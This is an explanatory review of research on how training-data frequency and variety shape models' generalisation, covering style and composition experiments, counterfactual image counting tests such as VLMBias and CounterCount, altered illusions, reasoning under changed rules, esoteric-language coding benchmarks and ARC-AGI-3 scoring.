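| Sketches of the other classes | 19.2 |
| Sketches of objects outside the answer list | 27.1 |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of the other classes | 28.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of objects outside the answer list | 36.9 |
| Other styles, and sketches of all classes | 44.3 |

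Adding images in other styles to the training data raised accuracy by about 10 points, even when the model had never seen a sketch. Adding sketches of the other classes left accuracy unchanged or slightly lowered it. The team suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of 50 classes, a model can learn to assign every sketch to one of those 50, even a sketch of something else.

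To test this explanation, the team replaced those sketches with ImageNet-Sketch drawings of objects that weren't among the possible answers. The model could still learn about sketches, but the shortcut could no longer cause wrong answers on the test. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. The new accuracy was about 70% of the way from the result with no other styles to the result with sketches of everything. This supports the explanation, although the new drawings also came from a different collection, which may have helped in other ways.

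A model recognised 50.7% of the quickdraw doodles from classes whose doodles it had trained on, but only 1.7% of those from other classes. It had learned to recognise familiar doodles without connecting them to what it had learned about the same objects in other styles. The team's analysis of the model's internal workings, covered in the later discussion of representations, supports this explanation.

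Kempf and colleagues suggest that composition could also explain the 2023 pruning result, where the close matches had been removed but other drawings remained. This is plausible, though they note that other factors could be involved. One of their results also qualifies the earlier finding about captions, which may help somewhat even though the choice of images matters much more. Ordinary classifiers also gained from a wider range of styles, but CLIP models consistently did better, which the team attributes to the richer information in captions.

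### More data or more varied data

A developer who wants a model to handle new combinations could collect more images of the same kind or images of more combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, compared the two using simple images such as coloured digits and computer-generated shapes. Each image had two labelled properties, such as colour and shape, with n possible values each, giving n × n combinations. They trained networks on k combinations for each value and tested them on the rest. For example, ten gestures and ten kinds of clothing would give 100 combinations, and with k set to 2, 20 would be used for training and 80 for testing.

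The networks had trouble even with a small grid of three values per property, where training included two of the three combinations for each value. They were nearly perfect on the combinations they had seen, but on unseen ones their accuracy at recognising digits fell by around 78%. Accuracy fell much less for other properties, and in every dataset it fell by no more than 17% for at least one of them.

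To test whether more data would help, the team allowed only one combination per value and increased the number of images fourfold, from 7,500 to 30,000 on two of the datasets, with up to 120,000 images on two others. Accuracy on unseen combinations still fell by 60% to 80%. If red always goes with squares and blue always goes with circles, a network can name the shape from its colour alone, and training on more red squares will not correct this. Real data are less extreme but have similar gaps. In LAION-400M, most possible pairings of a noun with an adjective are missing, and even plausible ones like "melted apple" are rare or absent.

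Training on a wider variety of combinations helped much more. When training covered between a quarter and three-quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the unseen ones reached about 60% to 80%. Above three-quarters, it passed 90% on most of the datasets. In the example with gestures and clothing, that would mean showing the network more than 75 of the 100 combinations to get the rest mostly right. Networks may need even more than this, because the team chose the best version of each network by its test accuracy, which nobody can do in practice.

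The team also trained small classifiers on top of existing models, including CLIP. These classifiers beat the network trained from scratch, but they also improved when training covered more combinations. Pretraining on a large collection therefore reduced the need for varied training data but did not eliminate it.

### How accuracy rises with frequency

Researchers have also counted how often concepts narrower than styles appear in training data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets. Most were objects, but some were actions, such as diving or brushing teeth. The team counted an image-caption pair as an example of a concept only if the caption contained the word and an image-tagging model found the concept in the picture. They did this for five datasets, the largest being LAION-400M, and compared the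 counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image-generating models.

The results followed a log-linear pattern. For CLIP models, the average accuracy on concepts with frequency f was roughly

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀ f

where a and b depend on the model and the task. Each tenfold increase in frequency therefore goes with the same gain in accuracy, b points. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 goes with as large a gain as going from 100,000 to a million.

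A rare gesture shows how demanding this is. Suppose that a collection of 400 million pairs includes 50 of a police officer signalling a driver to reverse, that a CLIP model trained on it recognises the signal 20% of the time, and that b is 10 points. (All of these numbers are invented for the illustration.) Getting to 70% takes another 50 points, or five tenfold increases:

50 × 10⁵ = 5,000,000 examples

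If the developer collected more of the web and the gesture stayed equally rare, the collection would have to grow 100,000-fold, to 40 trillion pairs. Doubling it would add only 3 points, because log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3. Staging photographs of the gesture would be far cheaper, but the developer would still need 5 million of them.

The number of examples needed depends heavily on the slope, b. The developer would need about 16,000 if b were 20 points, but 500 billion if b were 5 points. If the officer invents the signal on the spot, f is zero, so its logarithm is undefined and the formula gives no prediction.

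More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost negligibly rare relative to the size of the collections. The collections also tended to lack the same concepts, even though their makers had gathered and filtered the data in different ways. The correlations between their concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, so one web collection is unlikely to fill the gaps in another.

The team then built a test called Let It Wag!, which has 130,000 images with hand-checked labels and covers 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They ran 40 CLIP models on it, and accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. Among the more capable models, however, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed. A bigger model or a better training set can therefore raise accuracy on concepts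 that are rare in web data. None of these models was an assistant of the kind people use in late 2026, so this ratio is unknown for current assistants.

### Predicting accuracy on unseen pairs

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP mostly doesn't need to see pairs of objects together in training to handle them. This matters because the 945 object names in their study can form 446,040 pairs, and training data could not realistically include many examples of every pair as well as of every object.

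Their tests were retrieval tasks, in which a model has to find the image that belongs to a caption or the caption that belongs to an image. They kept the test items whose objects had each appeared in the model's training data but never all together. A model passed an item if the right match was among its top ten. CLIP models did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones when searching for images, and slightly worse when searching for captions.

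The team could also predict success from the frequencies of the single objects, using their geometric mean. For two objects this is

f_avg = √(f₁ × f₂)

If one object appears a million times and the other 100 times, the geometric mean of their counts is 10,000, the same as for two objects that appear 10,000 times each. Doubling either count raises the mean by the same amount, but this takes only 100 new images for the rare object and a million for the common one. Developers would therefore gain most from adding examples of rare objects, and the team recommends balancing the data this way.

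This seems much more encouraging than the experiments on sketches and coloured shapes, but the task was easier. To find a picture of a dog beside a piano, a model may only need to rank ten pictures of pianos first, without working out how the dog and the piano relate. In a traffic scene, the relation can be crucial, because an officer waving at a car and a pedestrian waving at an officer may involve the same objects.

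Some of the "unseen" combinations may also have been in the training data. The team counted an object only when the caption mentioned it and the image-tagging model detected it, but captions often omit background objects. The team says this is why 89% to 98% of the items in the caption search counted as new combinations, compared with 17% to 44% in the image search. A model could still have learned from the uncounted images. An item with three or more objects also counted as new even if every pair of those objects had occurred in training.

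The method covers only tangible objects because the team could not reliably count actions or styles. The result therefore doesn't yet extend to gestures such as a raised palm.

### Is frequency the cause?

The log-linear relation comes from counting what was already in the data, and common concepts differ from rare ones in other ways. A tropical kingbird is rare on the web and also easy to confuse with other kingbirds, while few things look like a dog. People may also caption rare things less accurately. Either difference could lower accuracy on rare concepts even if the number of examples had no effect.

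Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from the deduplicated LAION collection and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy dropped substantially but still rose linearly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so near copies of test images can't be the cause of the pattern. The team also found the pattern in models trained on 30 million artificial images with artificial captions, where the mix of concepts was deliberately different from the web's. The relation is therefore less likely to be a quirk of how people post pictures, although an image generator may itself draw rare things badly.

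Neither check changes the frequency of one concept while keeping everything else the same. A direct test would train several models on data that differ only in the number of kingbird photographs, say 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and measure how accuracy changes with that number.

In the LAION-Natural experiments, replacing 13 million photographs with renditions while keeping the total at 57 million images raised accuracy on renditions from 17.8% to 40.8%. The added renditions clearly caused the improvement, but returns diminished quickly. A random LAION set with an estimated 4.5 to 8 million renditions gave 39.6%, while a set with 16 million gave 42.1%. This is roughly consistent with a logarithmic relation, but the random set also included many ambiguous images, so the comparison can't establish the exact curve.

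For single objects and pairs of objects, the evidence is still correlational. Frequency is a good predictor, and the experiments on styles make it reasonable to think that more examples would help. But the calculation for the police officer's signal uses a line that researchers fitted across thousands of different concepts, and nobody has shown that adding photographs of one gesture would move it along that line.

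### A removal from a frontier model

Academic groups can't afford to retrain the largest models, but a developer can compare versions of its own. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed security-related material from the training of a new language model, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents as the company's most capable model with downloadable weights. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal security test, while a similar version trained with the material scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Even without the material, the new model outperformed its predecessor.

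The removal lowered the score by 9.5 points, or about a tenth. One explanation for the small loss is that the model generalises to security tasks from its general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately preserved.

But the removal was incomplete. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material from mid-training, which comes between pretraining and fine-tuning, and from reinforcement learning. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the new model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. The new model could therefore still draw on whatever the base had learned about security during pretraining.

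This makes the case more like the 2023 pruning of LAION than like LAION-Natural. The developer removed the most relevant material but left much related material in place, and performance fell only a little. Separating transfer from leftover knowledge would require also removing the material from pretraining and retraining the model from scratch.

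## Pictures altered to contradict what models expect

Accuracy on a concept tends to rise with the number of training examples, but having many examples can also cause mistakes. A model trained on many pictures and descriptions of four-legged dogs has a strong prior that dogs have four legs. To test whether a model's answers follow the prior or the picture, researchers use counterfactual pictures, which change one visible fact about a familiar subject, and ask about that fact. If a picture shows a dog with five legs, the answer "five" follows the picture, "four" follows the prior, and "seven" is some other mistake. Dogs, legs and the number five are all common in training data, so only the combination is new.

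### Counting familiar things

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built a test called VLMBias from seven kinds of picture. They ran it on five models from the first half of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

| Subject | Alteration | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12 |
| Car and shoe logos | A changed element, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.13 |
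| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25 |
| Chess and Chinese chess | One piece missing from the starting position, or replaced | 26.25 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26 |
| Optical illusions | Changed so that the right answer flips (score includes unaltered versions) | 50.87 |
| Grids of dots or tally marks | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44 |

The mean over all seven was 17.05%, and 75.70% of answers matched the expected but wrong one. For the animals, the team had an image generator draw 91 birds and mammals and add a leg to each, then checked the results by hand. They asked the models "How many legs does this animal have?" and a reworded version of the same question. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never answered correctly. Across the five models, 94% of the wrong answers were the animal's normal number of legs.

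On 66 unaltered pictures, all five models named the subject and gave the right answer every time. This shows that they knew the normal case, but not that they could count. A model that recognises a Go board can answer "19" without counting any lines, so the low score on game boards may partly reflect trouble counting 18 or 20 lines. The animal pictures are better evidence because three or five legs should be easy to count.

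Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only the picture raised mean accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70. Writing the subject's name above the picture lowered it by 4.49. Removing or changing the background helped far more, raising accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and reducing the share of answers that matched the expected one from 75.70% to 35.12%. The background therefore does much to trigger the expected answer. But almost half of the answers that stopped following the prior became other wrong counts.

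The strength of the effect depends on the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2% of original pictures but only 15.1% of edited ones. For the edited pictures, 84.5% of its answers matched the count it would expect from prior knowledge. On pictures from industry, it did better on the edited versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%).

### How five legs become four

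Suppose a picture of a five-legged dog is 768 pixels square and the encoder divides it into patches 16 pixels wide, giving 48 × 48 = 2,304 patches. If a connector then merges each two-by-two block, the LLM receives 576 visual tokens, each covering 32 × 32 pixels. A leg 40 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall falls across roughly 15 of them, and many of those also contain grass or part of another leg. The LLM has to count the legs by combining information from many tokens, because no single token represents the fifth leg. Hundreds of other tokens, covering the head, fur and tail, indicate that the animal is a dog.

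The LLM then gives a probability to each possible answer. A simple way to picture the conflict is Bayes' rule:

odds of five against four = prior odds × P(leg tokens | five legs) / P(leg tokens | four legs)

Say that training favours four legs over five by 10,000 to 1 for anything that looks like a dog, and that the leg tokens are 100 times as likely to come from a five-legged dog. The odds are then 100 to 1 in favour of four. The model answers "four" with 99% probability, even though the evidence from the legs pointed the right way. (The numbers are invented, and a network need not calculate anything in this form.)

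The same wrong answer could have other causes. If the encoder lost the extra leg, the tokens for the legs would be about equally likely whether the dog had four legs or five, and the rest of the network could not recover the count. Or the tokens might contain clear evidence of five legs that the LLM hardly uses, because it can produce an answer just by recognising a dog.

Telling the model that the number of legs is unusual helps separate these cases, because it weakens the prior without changing the picture. If the prior was outweighing good evidence, accuracy should rise a lot. If the encoder lost the leg, the model should stop answering "four", but its accuracy should improve little.

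Vo and colleagues gave two models such a hint, along with one normal and one altered example picture. GPT-4.1's accuracy on animals rose from 9.52% to 60.81%. This fits a prior that had been overriding the image, but guessing may explain part of the gain. The animal in the altered example had five legs, as did three-quarters of the test animals, so a model that switched to answering "five" would have scored well. o4-mini gave the normal number in 97.25% of its answers without this help and 13.04% with it, but its accuracy only reached 8.30%. Its prior can't have been the only problem, since it kept miscounting after it had mostly stopped giving the expected answer.

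Evidence also suggests that the picture contains enough information for a right answer. A simple classifier could distinguish four-legged from five-legged animals about 95% of the time using the encoder output of one small model. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) changed the prior through wording alone. In one case, a caption about a girl smelling a mushroom led a model to give "nose" a probability of 0.998 before it received the image. Rewording the caption without changing its meaning cut that probability to 0.148, and the model's answer changed from "nose" to "face". The image was the same both times, so the first answer didn't come from missing visual detail. The ten published cases were chosen as examples, so they can't show how often this happens.

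### CounterCount

VLMBias includes tasks where counting is hard even without a misleading prior. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by keeping most counts small. It has 554 pairs of pictures, and the two pictures in each pair differ in one feature, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models chose from four possible answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

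The models' mean accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal pictures to 49.5% on altered ones. They gave the normal count for 39.1% of the altered pictures and some other wrong number for 11.4%. If the models were just bad at counting, their errors should have been more spread out. People who saw each picture for a few seconds scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. The human scores are based on majority votes among 25 people, which hide individual mistakes, but those mistakes are unlikely to explain the 48-point gap between people and models on altered pictures.

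The models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. The open-weight Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6% on the altered pictures. High accuracy on normal pictures therefore can't show whether a model counted what was in the picture or recalled the usual number.

Models gave the normal count for 64–67% of pictures with a part removed, but for only 22–36% of those with a part added. Relying on prior knowledge is often sensible when a part seems to be missing, because a dog with three visible legs in an ordinary photograph probably has a fourth behind them, whereas an extra leg is harder to explain.

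Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference, so recognising the subject in the picture must be enough to trigger the normal count. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some images had unrealistic counts.

The team also measured attention, the weight that a network gives each token when it computes an answer. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the counted parts about 35% more attention when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. For Gemma-3-4B, the difference was about 20%. Artificially raising attention to those parts improved accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models. The team concluded that models have the visual evidence but underuse it. This is probably true of some errors, since changing attention adds no information. But the gain is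 less than a tenth of the 42-point drop, and it is inflated because the team chose the best of 12 settings for each model. Most of the errors could still come from detail that the encoder lost, or from a prior too strong for extra attention to overcome.

### Illusions with the answer reversed

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles appear unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. Most descriptions say the two are the same size, so a model can give the right answer from memory. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) edited 27 classic illusions so that the right answer flipped, for example by making one circle larger. They also made control versions without the parts that create the illusion, such as the surrounding circles. They asked each model whether the two things were the same and whether they were different, and counted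 a case as correct only if both answers were right. The table shows the percentage correct for five of their 15 models.

| Model | Original illusion | Edited illusion | Original control | Edited control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 20.9 | 92.1 | 50.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
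| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 |

For GPT-5, the average over the two kinds of illusion is 48%, which looks like guessing but comes from giving nearly the same answer to both. To separate memory from weak vision, the team divided the size of the change in accuracy on illusions by the size of the change on controls, whether accuracy fell or rose:

R = |original illusion − edited illusion| / |original control − edited control|

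GPT-5's drop was 87.3 points on the familiar illusions and 44.3 on the controls, so R was 1.97. This is good evidence that its prior outweighed what it could otherwise detect. But it also failed almost half of the edited controls, which had no famous illusion to recall, so some of its errors must have another cause.

The team attributes the low values of the Qwen models to limited vision. A low R is harder to interpret than a high one because it can result from either poor vision or less reliance on memory. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an R of 0.13 largely because it failed most of the original illusions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had an R of 0.23 and did much better on the edited pictures.

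The team also told models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, GPT-5 gained 64 points on edited pictures but lost 84 on the originals. The team interprets the gain as visual ability that memory had suppressed. A simpler explanation is that the instruction made GPT-5 switch from mostly answering "same" to mostly answering "different", which would produce both the gain and the loss without any better use of the picture.

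### Failures without a familiar answer

If models failed only because they rely on prior knowledge, they should do well on pictures with no well-known answer to recall. Berman and Deng (2025), in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, tested this in spring 2025 with computer-generated pictures that require combining information from distant parts of the image.

In the comparing task, a model had to decide whether an object made of several shapes reappeared in a second picture, where it might have moved, turned or changed size. No model did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. In the searching task, each coloured shape in a grid carried a label naming the next one to find. Only o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly beat chance. In the tracing task, models had to follow a wire from a numbered port to a component. When all the wires were the same colour, the best model, Gemini 2.5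 Pro, scored 27%, against about 14% for guessing. Nearly every model did better when each wire had its own colour, which allowed it to match the two ends without tracing the wire. The only person tested scored 99.5–100% on the main versions of the three tasks.

These failures suggest that visual detail was missing or that the models couldn't combine it across the picture, since a prior about dogs or logos can't explain them. In one example, o4-mini transcribed every label in the grid correctly but got the shapes and colours wrong. A wrong step often led the models to a label for a shape that wasn't in the grid, but none of them went back to correct the mistake.

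*SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) shows that models can miss content in a picture at one size but find it at another. The researchers generated 112 scenes containing a hidden word or object that people can make out by squinting or stepping back. Eleven models found at most 5.36% of these when asked directly, and telling them to zoom in or out didn't help. Shrinking the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels raised this to 91–100%. Shrinking removes most of the fine texture, so the hidden shape dominates what the encoder receives.

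### Whether the fault can be repaired

People also miss things they don't expect, and someone leafing through a magazine might not notice that a dog has five legs. But these tests ask for a count, and people usually count when asked to. Vo and colleagues found that people working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96% on VLMBias, and could count animal legs almost perfectly after two seconds. Comparing models with people is fair for legs, but less clearly so for the harder boards and patterns.

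Longer reasoning and image tools have had mixed results. On part of VLMBias, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then fell. This is a correlation and may reflect harder pictures leading to longer reasoning. In CounterCount, turning on reasoning in four models added 3.8 points on average. With tools for cropping and zooming, o4-mini improved only from 23.18% to 25.08% on VLMBias, partly because it used them for just 30% of questions. When it used them, its mean accuracy was 51.59%, but only 8.33% on animals.

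Training models to point at each object before counting worked much better on animals. Molmo-72B, an open model with this training, counted 90% of the altered animals' legs correctly when it pointed. Moondream-2B, a far smaller model, scored 74%. So the extra leg was visible enough for a model to count, and the model didn't need to be very large.

Scores have since risen sharply for some developers. ByteDance's *Seed2.0* lists VLMBias results of 21.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 28% for GPT-5.2 and 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, all released in late 2025, and 77.4% for its own Seed2.0 Pro. According to AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that collects benchmark scores, the best result on 21 October 2026 was 83.6%, from ByteDance's Seed2.1 Pro. VLMBias has been public since 2025, so developers could have trained on similar pictures. But Seed2.1 Pro's advantage is not limited to altered pictures. ByteDance's *Seed2.1*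 reports that it also leads on BabyVision, a different perception test, with 73.7% against 55.9% for GPT-5.5 and 22.2% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google seem to have no comparable VLMBias scores. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that had defeated the best models of 2025, but still reasoned about geometry only about as well as young children. The newsletter AGI Friday describes an informal test with a picture of a six-fingered hand. Claude Opus 5 counted all six digits. Another model, Sol, miscounted three times in a row, but corrected its answer each time the tester told it to count systematically. At least in that case, information about the extra finger had probably reached the model, which didn't use it at first.

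## Language and reasoning tasks moved away from familiar forms

A model's prior can override a rule as easily as it can override a picture. In base 10, 35 + 46 is 81. In base 8, the method is the same except that a column carries when it reaches eight, and the sum is 103. Base-10 sums are far more common in training text, so a model's prior favours 81.

To separate skill from recall, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 and other models of the time eleven kinds of task, first in the usual form and then with one rule changed, such as arithmetic in another base. The models mostly beat chance under the changed rules but did clearly worse than under the familiar ones. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths word problems, into templates and varying the names and numbers. Most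 models lost accuracy when the numbers changed, and some lost far more when a question included an added irrelevant detail.

Those scores come from 2023 and 2024 models. High scores on the same tests today would be hard to interpret, because developers can easily train for both formats.

### Small models trained from scratch

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch so that they could fully control the training data. The data consisted of strings of letters and a few operations, such as moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet or shifting the letters' positions. With those two operations, ABCD becomes NOPQ and then OPQN. The models learned to write out each intermediate string before the answer, a practice called chain-of-thought.

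The team then varied one thing at a time, testing new combinations of operations, new lengths of strings and chains, and prompts with tokens added, removed or replaced. The models were almost perfect on the forms they had trained on but got worse as the tests moved away from those forms, often failing completely. They sometimes wrote plausible steps and then a wrong answer. A little extra training on a new form quickly repaired the failure, which suggests that the models had learned particular forms rather than a general procedure.

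The study shows that a network can write convincing steps without having learned a method that transfers, but it doesn't show that large models work this way. A model trained on trillions of tokens has seen problems in many more lengths and formats, and such variety helped a lot in the experiments on coloured shapes. Small models are useful for finding causes, but measuring how strong the effect is in large models requires testing large models.

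### Reusing one learned step

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion from theory in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They argue that chain-of-thought can generalise because the model applies the same learned predictor repeatedly, each time to the text it has written so far. For example, a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German, but has seen no examples of English into German, can do the new task by writing out the French first, because it already knows both steps.

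Let a task have T steps of k tokens each. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, capped at a maximum B. Let Rᵢ be the average loss on step i when everything written before it is correct. The bound is

expected loss on the final answer ≤ (B · k / log 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

The model always outputs its most probable token. If that token is wrong, the right one had a probability of at most one half, so its loss was at least log 2, and the loss averaged over the step's k tokens was at least (log 2)/k. A step with average loss Rᵢ can therefore go wrong in at most a fraction Rᵢ · k / log 2 of cases. The final answer is correct if every step is correct, and the penalty for a wrong answer is at most B, so summing these fractions over the steps and multiplying by B gives the bound.

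For example, in a nine-step task with an average loss of 0.01 per step and B = 4.6, the bound is 0.60 if each step is one token long, which is a useful guarantee. If each step is 50 tokens long, the bound is 30, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 4.6 anyway. For steps as long as an ordinary sentence, the bound explains why reasoning might generalise but puts no practical limit on errors.

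Liang and colleagues also work out how uncertainty about the loss depends on the number of training examples. If each of T steps had its own predictor trained on n examples, the uncertainty would be about 1/√n per step, or T/√n in total. A single shared predictor learns from all nT examples, so its average loss is uncertain by about 1/√(nT) and its total loss over T steps by about √(T/n). For nine steps with 900 examples each, ignoring constants, sharing the predictor reduces the total uncertainty from 0.3 to 0.1. The step losses themselves still add up, and the team constructs a case in which no better bound is possible because one mistake spoils everything after it.

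The most important assumption is that each step is in-distribution, even though the whole task isn't. If the steps differ from those in training, the bound gains a term for each step, equal to the largest gap between training loss and test loss that any predictor in the family could have. Nobody can measure this term for a commercial model, which is also true of the divergence in Ben-David's theorem. The theory also requires the written record to contain all the information needed for the next step, and it covers training on correct worked steps, not the reinforcement learning that developers use for their reasoning models.

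To test the idea, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to apply chains of operations to strings of Greek letters. The operations included reversing a string, doubling each letter and moving the first letter to the end. The first three training sets in the table contained about 5,000 individual steps each, with the working written out. The last set had the same problems as the second but included only the final answers.

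| Training examples | 3 steps (%) | 5 steps (%) | 7 steps (%) | 9 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, with working | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three steps, with working | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three and five steps, with working | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Three steps, answers only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

Writing out the steps helped a great deal, and a model trained on three-step chains could handle nine-step chains. When one operation appeared in training only on its own and never in a chain, accuracy on nine-step chains was still between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation. Accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85.4% to 67.6% when the written steps left out the current string and the list of remaining operations.

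The top row is further from the theory. If every step failed independently at the same rate, a model that got 91.8% of three-step chains right would get about 77% of nine-step chains right, but this model got 22.3%. A likely reason is that its single-step training examples never included a list of eight remaining operations, so the individual steps were out-of-distribution too.

The test on GSM8K is weaker evidence. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned two older models, Llama2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, on 30,000 problems from another maths collection, MetaMathQA. Llama reached 39.1% accuracy and Qwen 79.2% after training with written steps, compared with 8.2% and 19.4% after training on answers alone. Choosing training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer changed accuracy by less than three points. But the team describes this as a shift within one family of problems,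 and Qwen had already scored 64.4% before this training. The result shows that small changes within school maths do little harm, but it does not show transfer to unfamiliar problems.

Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, tested a larger shift, from symbols to ordinary language. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on artificial puzzles with no real-world content: satisfying logical formulas, continuing number sequences and working backwards from a goal. They then tested the models on plain-English tasks, including detective stories and claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. Accuracy rose by up to 14.6 points, and training on deduction helped most. Larger models had written the worked solutions used in training, so the small models may have transferred a more careful way of setting out answers, as well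 as logic, to the new tasks.

### Programming in obscure languages

In EsoLang-Bench, Sharma and Chopra kept the problems the same and changed the programming language. They wrote 80 problems at four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program counted as correct only if it passed all six of the problem's tests. The models received the problem and the language's documentation. In some conditions they also received worked examples or error messages from earlier attempts.

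The best of the five models tested, which came from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Moonshot, solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The highest score in the obscure languages was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, where the program is a two-dimensional grid and execution moves around it in different directions. GPT-5.4 solved nine problems, all from the easiest level, with up to five attempts at each and feedback from an interpreter. No model solved a problem above that level in any of the five obscure languages. Including three solved examples in the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

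Programs failed in different ways depending on the language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 often wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing, for example by moving one memory cell too far. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its attempts failed before they could run. Sharma and Chopra link this difference to how scarce each language is in training data.

The paper's repository counts don't fit that explanation well. Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, has 125 tagged repositories on GitHub, and Befunge-98 has 86. Yet models did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace. They did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, which has more than 20 times as many repositories. The languages also differ in difficulty, because their inventors made them awkward on purpose. Even a good Python programmer with a Brainfuck manual would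 struggle to write a sorting routine at the first attempt. The gap between 100% and 11.2% therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty, and the benchmark can't separate them.

Giving models tools changed the results within months. In March 2026, Sharma and Chopra reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 13.8% on Brainfuck when it could run and correct its programs. In June, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra) tested six agents with a persistent workspace, a file editor and a shell on problems from the same benchmark in four of the languages. Vaughan (2026) reports a gap of 88.4 points between the best and worst agents, so the best must have scored at least 88.4%. On a popular benchmark of ordinary software repairs, the same six agents scored within 6.6 points of each other.

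The strongest agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often avoided writing the obscure language themselves. They wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, then debugged the Python. This turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, as an experienced programmer might do. The high score shows that these agents can work around an unfamiliar notation when they have a computer to work with, but not that the underlying models became fluent in Brainfuck.

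### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of reasoning tests devised by the researcher François Chollet. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games with no instructions. Players must work out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

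The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level that a model completes, it is

level score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 20 actions and the model needs 40, the model scores 25%. With 200 actions it scores 1%, and with 15 it scores 100%, since there is no bonus for beating the human. Later levels count for more. Thinking is free, because only actions in the game count.

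Under this formula, different kinds of performance can produce the same score. A model would score about 30% if it completed 30% of the levels (weighted by importance) as efficiently as the human, or if it completed every level with 1.8 times as many actions as the human. A model that completed every level with ten times as many actions would score 1%.

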